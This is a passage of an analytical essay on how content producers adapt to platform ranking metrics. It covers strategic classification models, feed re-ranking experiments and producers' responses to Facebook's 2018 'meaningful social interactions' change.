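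But producers don't all respond equally, and Hardt's equations show that this can change the ranking. Suppose a careful post has an independent part of 10 and an echo of 0.2, and a careless post by a more responsive producer has an independent part of 6 and an echo of 0.6. Without regularisation, the careful post settles at 10/0.8 = 12.5 and the careless one at 6/0.4 = 15, so the careless post ranks higher. A penalty of δ = 1 restores the right order in this case, with scores of 5.6 for the careful post and 4.3 for the careless one.

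The independent part must also be quality in the first place. If the original raters mistook politeness for respect, retraining will recover their mistake.

Other work from 2026 addresses the case where ε is too large. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that just past the threshold, finding a stable model with many interacting settings can be as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, a problem unlikely to have an efficient solution. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this difficulty by allowing a mixture of models. It uses the successive models from any learning algorithm with "no regret", meaning that over time the algorithm does about as well as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. A random choice among those models is approximately stable however people respond, even if they respond in sudden jumps.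 Stability here still concerns only prediction error.

Producers usually post on more than one platform, which can make the condition harder to meet. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) covers several learners that retrain on data they jointly influence. It replaces ε with a matrix of how strongly each learner's changes affect every other learner, and guarantees convergence if the matrix's spectral radius, roughly its long-run growth factor, is below 1. Suppose the average number of links is 10 plus 0.6 times each of two platforms' previous bars, and each platform sets its next bar at that average. Either platform alone would settle at 25. Together they have a growth factor of 1.2, and their bars follow the runaway sequence in the table above.

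### When producers compete

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for the top of a feed. Only one post can hold that place, whereas every post that passes a threshold is promoted. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality (q) and gaming (g) to put into it. The platform's metric rises with both, but gaming raises it with less effort. Readers like quality, dislike gaming, and refuse any item whose value to them is below zero. The platform shows each reader the item with the highest metric among those the reader would accept, and being shown is worth 1 to the item's creator. Immorlica and colleagues had engagement in mind, but the model would also fit a construct score that rises with both careful argument and padding.

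In the simplest version of the model by Immorlica and colleagues, a creator chooses an item's quality, q, and its amount of gaming, g. The metric is q + g, the creator's cost is q + γg, and the reader's utility is q − g/t + α. Here γ is the cost of each unit of gaming, between 0 and 1, t is the reader's tolerance for gaming, and α is the reader's utility from an item that took no effort. If t and α are both 1, an item can carry one unit of gaming without any quality, but every further unit of gaming needs a unit of quality to keep readers from leaving. Creators who want a higher score therefore raise both together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when γ is above 0 and readers are equally tolerant, items with more gaming have at least as much quality.

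They looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using an author's apparent anger as a proxy for gaming and a tweet's number of favourites as a proxy for quality. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. This is weak support, because favourites are a form of engagement and angry tweets may attract more of them.

They also show that making gaming more expensive can lower the quality readers get. Creators have to game to win, and none will spend more than the prize of 1, so a higher cost of gaming leaves them less to spend on quality. With g = q + 1, the highest affordable quality is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is 1 when gaming is free, 0.82 when γ is 0.1 and 0.33 when γ is 0.5. In the example with a bar, costlier links helped careful producers because they could pass without gaming. Whether a platform should make gaming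 more expensive therefore depends on whether producers can still win through honest work alone.

Ranking by engagement can also leave readers worse off than random recommendations would. If gaming is free and readers are alike, competition among creators drives readers' utility down to zero. With random recommendations, creators have no reason to invest in quality or gaming, and readers get a utility of α, which is 1 here. When readers differ in tolerance, either system can be better for them. These differences can also make ranking by engagement produce less engagement than ranking by quality, although it produces at least as much when readers are identical.

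All of this assumes that readers notice and dislike gaming. That is plausible for clickbait, but readers may never notice an irrelevant citation or an insincere "good point". In the model, markers that go unnoticed correspond to a very high tolerance, t. If t is 100, an item can carry 100 units of gaming before it needs any quality, but with γ at 0.1 gaming is worthwhile for a creator only up to 10 units, so creators invest nothing in quality. Competition may therefore have worse results under a construct score with inconspicuous markers than under the engagement metrics that Immorlica and colleagues had in mind.

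Later models change some of these conclusions. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, Wang, Xu and Li (2025) study creators who tailor their work to the platform's estimate of readers' tastes. The level of regularisation that serves readers best is generally lower when creators compete than when content is fixed, and experiments with film ratings and Amazon reviews produced the same result. In Hardt's work, retraining is stable only with enough regularisation, so a platform that wants both stability and satisfied readers may have to compromise.

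Immorlica and colleagues prove that their game always has an equilibrium. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) describes how an equilibrium can fail to exist when creators use generative AI that draws on other people's work, because each can cut back and rely on the others' effort. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), no creator at equilibrium strictly prefers to work by hand, even though the platform can pay compensation.

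Competition can also change what people say without changing what they think. In *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media*, Kanik and Hakobyan (2024) model people with fixed opinions who choose what to post to win likes. In their model, some opinions can disappear from the platform even though as many people hold them as before. People who hide an unpopular view to gain likes can end up worse off than if everyone had posted sincerely, because they no longer see posts they agree with. If the reward were reach for low-animosity posts instead of likes, a feed could become calmer while its users stayed just as hostile.

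### What the models leave out

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that most work on strategic classification assumes people know the rule exactly. Real producers often have to infer it from which posts do well. Milli and colleagues mention romance novelists who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Because this kind of knowledge spreads gradually, they suggest raising a threshold gradually too.

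People may not need to know a decision rule to respond to it effectively. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring and loan applications. The simulated people took advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, none of which saw the decision rule. On average, their scores rose about as much as the standard theory predicts for people who know the rule, and sometimes more, though the advice varied more from person to person. This result may not extend to content ranking, because most people know that a lower debt ratio helps a loan application, but it is much less obvious what raises a platform's private score for compassion.

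The models only partly fit producers with harmful aims. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and assumed that a spammer would lose a lot by removing a link to malware because the message would then no longer serve its purpose. This assumption works when the score penalises the harmful part of a message. But if the score penalises insults, a politician can delete an insult, keep a call to ignore the courts, and lose very little.

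An influence operation may also value reach more than honest producers do, since it doesn't have to earn its costs back. Suppose one starts with 19 links, pays 2 for each extra link like everyone else, and values promotion at 50 instead of 10. It can afford 25 more links, so only a bar above 44 links keeps it out, but none of the ten careful producers could afford more than 34. Standard accuracy measures also count every wrong acceptance equally, whether the platform promoted a careless restaurant review or a call for violence.

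In most of these models, producers change a number or a list of numbers, but real producers change language. Replacing "crooked judges" with a link to the judges' ruling removes an insult and adds a source in one edit, and it may lead the author to read the ruling and drop the accusation. A model that counts the effort of gaming and the effort of improving quality separately can't easily describe an edit that does both. The effort of rewriting is also hard to model. If it is measured by how many words change, it is a metric in the mathematical sense, and Hardt and colleagues prove that for metrics in general, no efficient method can reliably find even a nearly optimal rule unless P = NP.

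Small edits can also have large effects, as when a post sits exactly on Piccardi and colleagues' threshold. When the ranker is a language model, the rule is a text prompt, and there is no obvious measure of the distance between two wordings of a prompt, as there is between thresholds of 20 and 25. Without such a measure, ε has no definite value.

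## Do feed experiments show how producers would respond?

Experiments with construct-based ranking have measured its effects on readers, and most of those effects are small improvements. The experiments gave producers no reason to write differently, so they can't show whether the benefits would grow or disappear once producers adapted.

### Effects on readers

| Study | Feed | People, including control groups | Change in feelings about the other party |
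|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, human ratings | Prepared feed, high-scoring posts moved down | 1,380 | Animosity 0.25 standard deviations lower |
| Jia and colleagues, GPT-4 ratings | Prepared feed, high-scoring posts moved down | 558 | Animosity 0.25 standard deviations lower |
| Piccardi and colleagues, reduced exposure | Own X feed, AAPA posts moved down | 727 | 2.11 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues, increased exposure | Own X feed, AAPA posts added | 529 | 2.48 degrees colder |
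| Stray and colleagues, five algorithms combined | Own Facebook, Reddit and X feeds | 9,386 | Polarisation index 0.027 standard deviations lower |

Re-ranking lowered animosity by 0.25 standard deviations in a prepared feed of political posts and by 0.027 over six months of ordinary browsing. If animosity is normally distributed, the average reader of the re-ranked feed felt less animosity than about 60 percent of those with the engagement-ranked feed in the first setting and 51 percent in the second.

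The degrees in the table come from a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline. The confidence interval for the 2.11-degree gain is 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. However, changing exposure moved feelings in opposite directions in the two halves of the experiment, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Readers shown fewer AAPA posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

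Stray and colleagues found that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Piccardi's, which covers only warmth towards the other party. Two of the five algorithms individually had significant effects on polarisation: the one that added reliable news (0.044 standard deviations) and the one that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042). The trial was too small to show that these two worked better than the others. Support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

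The algorithms also had drawbacks. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, though it rose by 0.32 on X. An index of people's experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the news algorithm and one that replaced political posts with posts challenging stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

### Why producers had nothing to adapt to

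The posts in Jia's prepared feed predated the experiment. In the other two trials the posts were new, but a browser extension changed only what the participants saw. Suppose a politician's post normally reaches 100,000 people, ten of whom have the extension. If the extension removes the post from all ten feeds, the politician loses 0.01 percent of the post's usual reach and has no way of noticing. The trials therefore show what happens when an algorithm chooses among posts that people wrote for the platforms' usual rankings.

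In Piccardi's experiment, about a tenth of what participants saw was AAPA, so a typical reader viewing 94 posts a day might see ten such posts. The intervention cut exposure by 91 percent, which leaves about one. If the producers of five of those ten posts learned to express the same hostility in words that the model doesn't detect, their posts would return to their old places in the feed, and the reader would see about 5.4 hostile posts a day. The model would detect only 0.4 of them, so the measured reduction would be 96 percent, while the real one would be 46 percent.

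It is unclear how the five reworded posts would affect readers. The rewording might help if insults make people dislike the other party, even though the authors are as hostile as before, but it might not help at all if the accusations cause the dislike.

A fixed supply of posts can also hide weaknesses in a score. Stray and colleagues removed Jigsaw's "nuance" attribute from their algorithms because it mostly measured comment length. A flaw like this makes the ranking less accurate in a browser-extension trial, but if a platform used the score for everyone, it would also give people a reason to pad their comments.

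Many participants also produced content on a small scale by posting and commenting. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how many posts or replies their participants wrote. Stray's team collected 1.2 million posts and comments from its participants but had not yet analysed the text when it announced its results.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People who saw less of it also changed what they wrote, and their own posts became less toxic. The extension didn't alter how the platforms ranked those posts, so it gave people no new incentive to be polite. They may have had less to be angry about, or fewer insults to copy.

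### Two predictions

Stray and colleagues expect a platform that adopted such algorithms to see larger benefits than their trial found. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary of the trial, gives three reasons. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their browsing. People who become less polarised also share less polarising material, which would spread the effect to others. Journalists and politicians might also become more constructive if the ranking rewarded it.

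The opposing prediction is that producers will learn only to sound constructive. Scores would then improve across the platform, while the benefit to readers stayed the same or shrank.

Both predictions assume that producers care about reach, but they differ on why producers are hostile. If producers use hostility mainly to get attention, many will drop it once it stops working. If they mean what they say, or need hostility to mobilise supporters, a penalty gives them a reason to disguise it.

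Some evidence supports the idea that attention drives hostility. *Posting Politics* (2025), a Columbia University doctoral dissertation, models two producers competing for reach among people who engage both with posts they agree with and with posts they strongly oppose. With enough engagement from opponents, the producers' content becomes polarised even if neither they nor the public are. Interviews with creators, including media staff for members of Congress, supported this finding. However, when Piccardi and colleagues looked only at political posts, AAPA posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Stray and colleagues cite other research in which hostility towards the other side did attract more engagement, so the size of this effect may depend on the platform and the audience.

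Both predictions could also be right about different producers, since a local newspaper has a reputation to protect and an influence operation usually doesn't.

### Giving producers more attention

Several platforms have run experiments that change how much attention producers get. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) describes one in which Facebook randomly selected 2 percent of producers and increased the distribution of their posts to their followers. These producers received 26 percent more likes and 9 percent more comments than a control group, but they posted only 0.19 percent more.

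*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyses a much larger experiment, which Twitter ran on 4.9 million users in September 2021. For two weeks, Twitter multiplied the relevance scores of a third of the users by 16, so that their tweets appeared higher in other people's feeds. In the following two weeks, the treated users spent about six minutes longer on Twitter than the control group, an increase of 1 percent.

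The response may have been weak partly because the extra attention was unevenly distributed. Boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, against 269 in the control group, but the median was eight in both groups. Twitter didn't tell users about the boost or show them how often their tweets appeared, so many boosted users had little to respond to. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that one additional like, retweet or reply led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on the platform, but led the most responsive 1 percent to spend more than two additional minutes each. The more responsive users tended to have more followers, which matters for ranking because their posts can reach more people.

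A little attention can have a larger effect on people who receive little of it. In *Paying Attention* (2023), Karthik Srinivasan used Reddit bots to add AI-written comments to posts and tracked 90,000 producers. Those who got three extra comments supplied 15 percent more posts, weighted by quality, over the next week. Six extra comments had no effect on average, apparently because other users more often voted those comments down or accused the commenters of being bots. Srinivasan found that well-received comments raised output and badly received ones lowered it.

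LinkedIn's experiments gave similar but less clear results. In one described in *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019), the company raised the profile of members who had been getting little feedback and lowered that of members who had been getting a lot. Taken together, these members were 0.3 percent more likely to contribute new content than a control group, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.09). *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes a later LinkedIn ranking that took account of how feedback affects creators. A simple version increased the number of creators retained by 5.26 percent. *Posting Politics* reports that Reddit Awards, which users give to content they like, seemed to make new users comment more but had little effect on experienced ones.

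These experiments show that attention can motivate people to post, although the average response is often small. They don't favour either prediction about content, because the extra attention didn't depend on what people wrote. If a user's insults and careful arguments get the same boost, the boost gives that user no reason to write fewer insults.

### Rewarding some content more than other content

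Two laboratory studies come closer, because the rewards in them depended on what people chose. Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation*, showed people 100 news posts, half of them true and half false, and let them share or skip each one. After sharing a post, some participants saw how many others had "liked" or "disliked" it, some saw how many had "trusted" or "distrusted" it, and some saw nothing. (The numbers came from an earlier group, although participants believed they were live.)

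When participants saw trust or distrust counts, their sharing rate was 18 percentage points higher for true posts than for false ones. The difference was about 8 points with likes or dislikes, and about the same with no feedback. Participants shared about as many posts overall whichever kind of feedback they saw. So people respond when the reward favours a better kind of content, which supports the prediction of Stray and colleagues.

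But participants couldn't edit anything, so the surest way to earn more trust was to share more true posts. A real producer could also take a false story and add an expert's name, a link or a calmer headline. The experiment's trust counts came from other people, who had clicked "trust" on true posts only about 10 percentage points more often than on false ones. With a difference that small, a false post could earn considerable trust through its presentation. Globig and colleagues show that people will choose better content when they can only choose what to share, but this is little evidence of what they would do if they could also change the wording.

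In *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023) asked 600 people to choose repeatedly among five options and paid them according to the points they earned. The options stood for political positions from one extreme to the other, but participants saw no political content, only their points, which followed a model of how an audience would react to each position. Participants chose one of the two extreme options 27 percent of the time when the points reflected only likes, and 13 percent of the time when dislikes also counted against them.

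The participants learned which choices were rewarded without having any opinion at stake. This fits the opposing prediction, that producers learn what scores well and supply it. It is also compatible with sincere improvement, since someone who moderates their posts for the reward may come to hold more moderate views. However, in Konovalova and colleagues' simulations, counting dislikes made extreme posts more common when people with extreme positions treated dislikes as a success. A politician who tells supporters that a platform is suppressing the truth might similarly benefit from a low construct score.

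On balance, the experiments support the assumption behind both predictions, that producers adjust to rewards, but they don't resolve the disagreement between the predictions. The theory in the previous section gives some reason to expect producers to change wording before substance, because wording is usually easier to change. However, that argument is based on incentives, and none of these experiments measured which of the two producers chose to change.

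### An experiment on producers

A platform could test the predictions by randomly assigning producers to three groups. In the conditional group, posts with good construct scores get 40 percent more reach and other posts get no boost. In the unconditional group, every post gets 20 percent more reach. A control group keeps its usual reach. If half of the conditional group's posts have good scores at the start, and both kinds of post usually reach the same number of people, the two boosts are equal on average. Any later difference in what these two groups write would then come from tying the boost to the score rather than from the extra reach.

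The platform should tell the conditional group which quality it rewards. Otherwise a null result might mean only that producers didn't notice the reward, just as many of the boosted users on Twitter may not have noticed their boost.

Producers also compete with each other, so, as Mummalaneni and colleagues point out, the effect of boosting a few users doesn't predict the effect of boosting all of them. If a platform multiplies everyone's score by 16, the order of posts stays the same and nobody gains. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) divides users and creators into groups together, because otherwise the same item can appear in both the experimental group and the control group. With this design, a conditional group of producers could compete for its own readers under its own rules. In LinkedIn's "ego clusters", researchers instead change the feeds of a member's connections and measure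 what the member does.

The experiment would have to run for months. *Creator-Side Recommender System* says that creators' activity rises too slowly for a single experiment to detect easily, and Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. The experiment would also need about 1,600 producers in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level. Dividing people into clusters would increase that number.

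Higher scores in the conditional group would be consistent with both predictions. To tell them apart, researchers could show new readers equally scored posts from before and after the change, without saying which is which, and measure the readers' warmth towards the other party. If the later posts leave readers colder, the same score no longer predicts the same effect on readers. Researchers could check whether more divisive news explains the difference by repeating the comparison with posts the control group wrote on the same dates.

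A producer who replaced insults with polite calls to ignore the courts might still pass that test. People would therefore also have to judge what the posts advocate, using criteria that producers hadn't seen.

GreenEarth, an open-source recommendation system that some of Stray's team are building for Bluesky and related apps, could eventually host such an experiment. A substantial share of a producer's audience would have to use its feeds, because a producer has no more reason to adapt to a feed that few followers use than to a browser extension.

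## How did producers respond to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"?

Facebook's News Feed change in January 2018 affected the reach of every publisher's and politician's posts, which gave producers good reason to respond. Facebook didn't randomise the change among producers, so the evidence of how they responded comes from leaked documents, interviews and a few analyses of posts.

The new ranking was based on a construct, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Facebook inferred MSI from what readers did, such as commenting or resharing, whereas the AAPA score comes from the words of a post. A producer could therefore raise a post's MSI score only by changing how readers responded.

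### From well-being to points

Ginsberg and Burke (2017), both Facebook employees, reviewed research on social media and well-being for the company in *Hard Questions*. According to Morris (2017), in *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health*, they concluded that reading the site passively can harm people's mood, while interacting with others, especially close friends, can improve their well-being. A month later, in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Facebook said it would prioritise friends and family and posts that start "back-and-forth discussion in the comments". But evidence about ways of using Facebook doesn't show that posts with more comments do their readers more good.

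Facebook also had a business reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, based on internal documents, that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that the company feared people might eventually stop using the site.

According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook put the first version of the metric together in little over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, combined the answers with its own data, and settled on these points for the first half of 2018:

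| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant at least five tokens (roughly, words) or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

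People in the survey had said that whom they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. The point system nearly reversed this, since a long comment from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine full-value likes from friends. Many users had also put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as between the sharer and the sharer's friends, yet a reshare with a few words of text earned 30 points.

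Another source of the weights may partly explain this. Facebook had run experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. Weights chosen this way reflect how well a comment gets its recipient to post again. The business needed that, but it can differ from how much the comment meant to the recipient.

### Why arguments scored well

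Publishers and politicians aren't users' Facebook friends, so the metric affected them mostly through reshares. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio) quotes an internal explanation that the system gave no credit for a user liking a New York Times post, but promoted posts that the user might reshare for friends to discuss or reshare again. Facebook called this "downstream MSI".

Suppose one in fifty people who see an article reshare it, whether the article is about self-care or about race. Each reshare of the self-care article brings ten likes from the sharer's friends, worth 10 points. Each reshare of the article about race brings ten likes and six long comments from friends who are arguing, worth 10 + 6 × 30 = 190 points. Each additional person shown the article therefore adds an average of 0.2 downstream points for the self-care article and 3.8 for the article about race.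 If the ranking follows the points, it will place the article about race much higher.

The formula did not account for the content of comments. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that a comment containing only a full stop earned 15 points, and that people often posted such comments to push a post up the feed. An angry reaction earned as much as a loving one, although later research at Facebook found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their posts. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry reaction to express dislike, which would have led Facebook to show them more of the posts they disliked.

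Facebook's ranking preserved part of the construct. According to one internal memo, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking favoured divisive posts. Hagey and Horwitz report that his main example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that posts about animals and self-care had trouble gaining attention, and that his staff felt "pressure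 to make bad content or underperform".

Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic was 13 percent lower in the first half of 2018 than in the previous six months. But a Facebook researcher checked part of his complaint that November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative. The same was true for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher expected some publishers to resist this incentive and others to profit from it. The researcher's memo supports Peretti's account of the incentive, but it didn't measure how many publishers had changed what they made.

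Other publishers lost more. Breitbart's traffic fell by 46 percent over the same period, and that of Topix, a site known for local forums, fell by 53 percent. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the change, after years of shifting policies, finally convinced them they couldn't rely on Facebook for traffic. Producers can respond to a ranking change by giving up on the platform instead of adapting to it, and those who leave may be the ones least willing to provoke arguments.

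The best-known figure comes from Poland. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one political party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80 percent negative, and that the team explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm. The figure is the party's own estimate, and the researchers didn't name the party or say how many posts it had made.

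Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had even shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. That would be a strong case of Campbell's law, because the pressure would have changed what the parties stood for as well as what they posted.

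Some party workers have said similar things publicly. Anna Sikora of Poland's left-wing party Razem told the Washington Post, in an article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), that the party's posts reached many people if they quoted a stupid statement by an opponent. Her team had tried short videos and sharing posts in groups instead, with little success. In the same article, Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran social media for Poland's far-right Confederation, called the ranking a "hate algorithm" but did not complain about it. He said his party was already good at emotional messages. The change may therefore have rewarded the party without requiring it to adapt.

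### Posts before and after the change

For the same article, Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analysed posts by the main Polish parties. Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts did well, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to be heavily shared. This matches what the parties said Facebook's ranking rewarded.

Batorski's analysis matches the parties' account of their own response less well. The main opposition party, Civic Platform, had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power and well before the new ranking. The governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Neither of the two largest parties therefore shows the reported negative shift on its own page at the expected time. However, Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting took place elsewhere. The unnamed party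 that reported the shift may also have been a smaller one.

Evidence from the United States also mostly shows whose posts gained engagement, rather than how producers changed their posts. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, a study in the journal *Research & Politics* compared engagement with the Facebook posts of local party groups. Engagement with Republican groups rose sharply after the change, although Democratic groups posted more often. Republican groups could have written more provocative posts, or readers could have seen more of the same kind of post as before.

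In Spain, the digital risk firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose by 43 percent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. The figure includes insults and threats from ordinary users as well as parties, and the clashes are an obvious alternative to Facebook's ranking change as the cause of the increase.

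### How a feed can get angrier with the same posts

Germano and colleagues model how this could happen without any response from producers. In their model, people and news items have positions on a line, clustered around the truth. A click raises an item's popularity by 1, or by 1 + η if the person also likes or shares it. More popular items rank higher, and people click more on higher-ranked items. People with more extreme views are more likely to like or share political news, but they only like or share items close to their own position.

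Raising η, the weight on sharing, therefore moves extreme items up the ranking. Engagement rises because more people with extreme views find something to share. Polarisation also rises, as does misinformation, which the model measures as the average distance of clicked items from the truth. The weight on sharing does harm in the model only when the people who share most are unrepresentative. If everyone were equally likely to share, raising η would reduce both misinformation and polarisation, since most people are near the middle. Germano and colleagues suggest that this case may describe restaurant reviews and other non-political content.

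The items in the model come from the same distribution whatever the value of η. Facebook's 2018 change could therefore have made feeds more extreme even if no producer had changed their behavior.

To test the model, Germano and colleagues compared surveys from before and after January 2018. In Italy, people who used the internet to form political opinions became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate range, relative to people who didn't. The average before the change was 36 percent. Their affective polarisation, or hostility towards other parties' supporters relative to their own, also rose, by about 0.9 standard deviations according to the article's text but 0.12 according to the figures in its table. In the United States, Facebook users became more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, relative to users of other social media. The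 increase was between 4.4 and 7.3 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls, from an average of 19 percent.

The Italian survey had no questions about Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018. Excluding January to March made the estimates, if anything, larger, but the remaining months still include the election's aftermath, and the effect on ideology became significant only in the third month after the change. Germano and colleagues also discuss experiments before the 2020 US election in which removing reshares from people's feeds led them to see more moderate news sources, without significantly changing their political attitudes. They suggest that a short experiment on a few users may miss effects that appear when everyone's feed changes. Those effects could include changes in what producers write, but the surveys measured readers' attitudes and can't show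 whether producers contributed.

### Where weights direct effort

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, bring producers into the calculation. Two producers compete to appear first in one user's feed. The platform predicts how likely the user is to click, like, comment and so on, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Each producer can pay to raise any of these behaviours without making the content better. At equilibrium, both put the same effort into behaviour j:

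e_j = f × w_j / A_j

Here w_j is the weight on the behaviour, A_j is how hard it is to manipulate, and f is the same for every behaviour. If a comment has a weight of 30 and a like a weight of 1, and comments are three times as hard to provoke, producers will put ten times as much effort into comments as into likes, and none into behaviours with no weight.

Both producers make the same effort, so the order of the posts doesn't change and both are worse off for having made it. Peretti described much the same problem when he complained about having to make bad content or underperform. But in the model, the content's value to readers is fixed, so the competition doesn't harm them. If producers compete by provoking arguments, readers are exposed to those arguments, and the model understates the harm.

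Milli and colleagues recommend giving more weight to behaviours that are "value-faithful", meaning that users are much more likely to do them for content they value on reflection than for content they don't. Hostile comments don't qualify, since people may write them precisely because they don't value the post. Before anyone adapts, the best weight for users is proportional to a behaviour's value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the platform's predictions. For producers' benefit, the paper also recommends favouring behaviours that are hard to manipulate. When the method was applied to about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook, the weights that were best for users also reduced misinformation and favoured higher-quality sites, although the method wasn't designed to do either. Like the feed experiments, though, this analysis only re-ranked existing content.

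### Facebook's corrections

Facebook reduced the weight on reactions in stages. Each emotional reaction had been worth five likes since 2017, and the company cut this to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. But at the last minute the company dropped a plan to give different reactions different weights worldwide. In 2020 it cut all reactions to 1.5 likes. That September it set the angry reaction to zero, raised "love" and "sad" to two likes, and stopped counting single-character comments.

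The angry reaction has received more attention than its share of the points justifies. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly points out that the fivefold weight applied to all the new emoji. A 2020 document lists 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry reactions would earn about 2.1 billion points, less than 2 percent of the points from love reactions and likes combined. They could still add a lot to the scores of the posts that attracted them.

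After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and one document recorded no effect on user activity. These findings don't show whether producers became less angry. Grabarczyk said a year later that the Confederation hadn't noticed much difference. Its posts could still earn points from comments and reshares.

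Facebook also removed downstream MSI from the ranking of political and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests suggested that this would reduce the spread of false content. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more broadly, but wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

Some corrections failed because scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that a few posts scored as much as a billion. Facebook usually penalized a harmful post by halving its score, which left a billion-point post with 500 million points, still at the top of the feed.

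Facebook later moved further away from ranking posts by comments and reshares. For political and health content, it began to favour posts that users considered worth their time over ones that riled them up, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by Election Law Blog. It also showed less political content, and Social Media Today reports that engagement didn't rise as a result. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, examined 5.2 million posts by 40 news organisations and found that news had become less visible. A political page that had learned to provoke comments under the 2018 weights would by then have needed a different strategy.

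### How much did the ranking cause?

The publishers' losses can't all be put down to MSI, because Facebook made other changes at around the same time. Eight days after announcing MSI, Facebook said in *News Feed FYI* (Mosseri, 2018) that it would also favour news from publications its users rated as trustworthy. *Platform transience* (Barrett and Kreiss, 2019) describes changes that affected political parties directly: Facebook began verifying political advertisers and archiving their advertisements, and stopped sending employees to work inside US campaigns. Facebook had also given reactions extra weight before it introduced MSI. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already taken account of likes, comments and shares.

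The company's main reply addressed a broader claim than the parties had made. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz, citing research that partisan divisions in the United States had grown for decades. But a ranking change can make a party more negative even in a country that was already divided.

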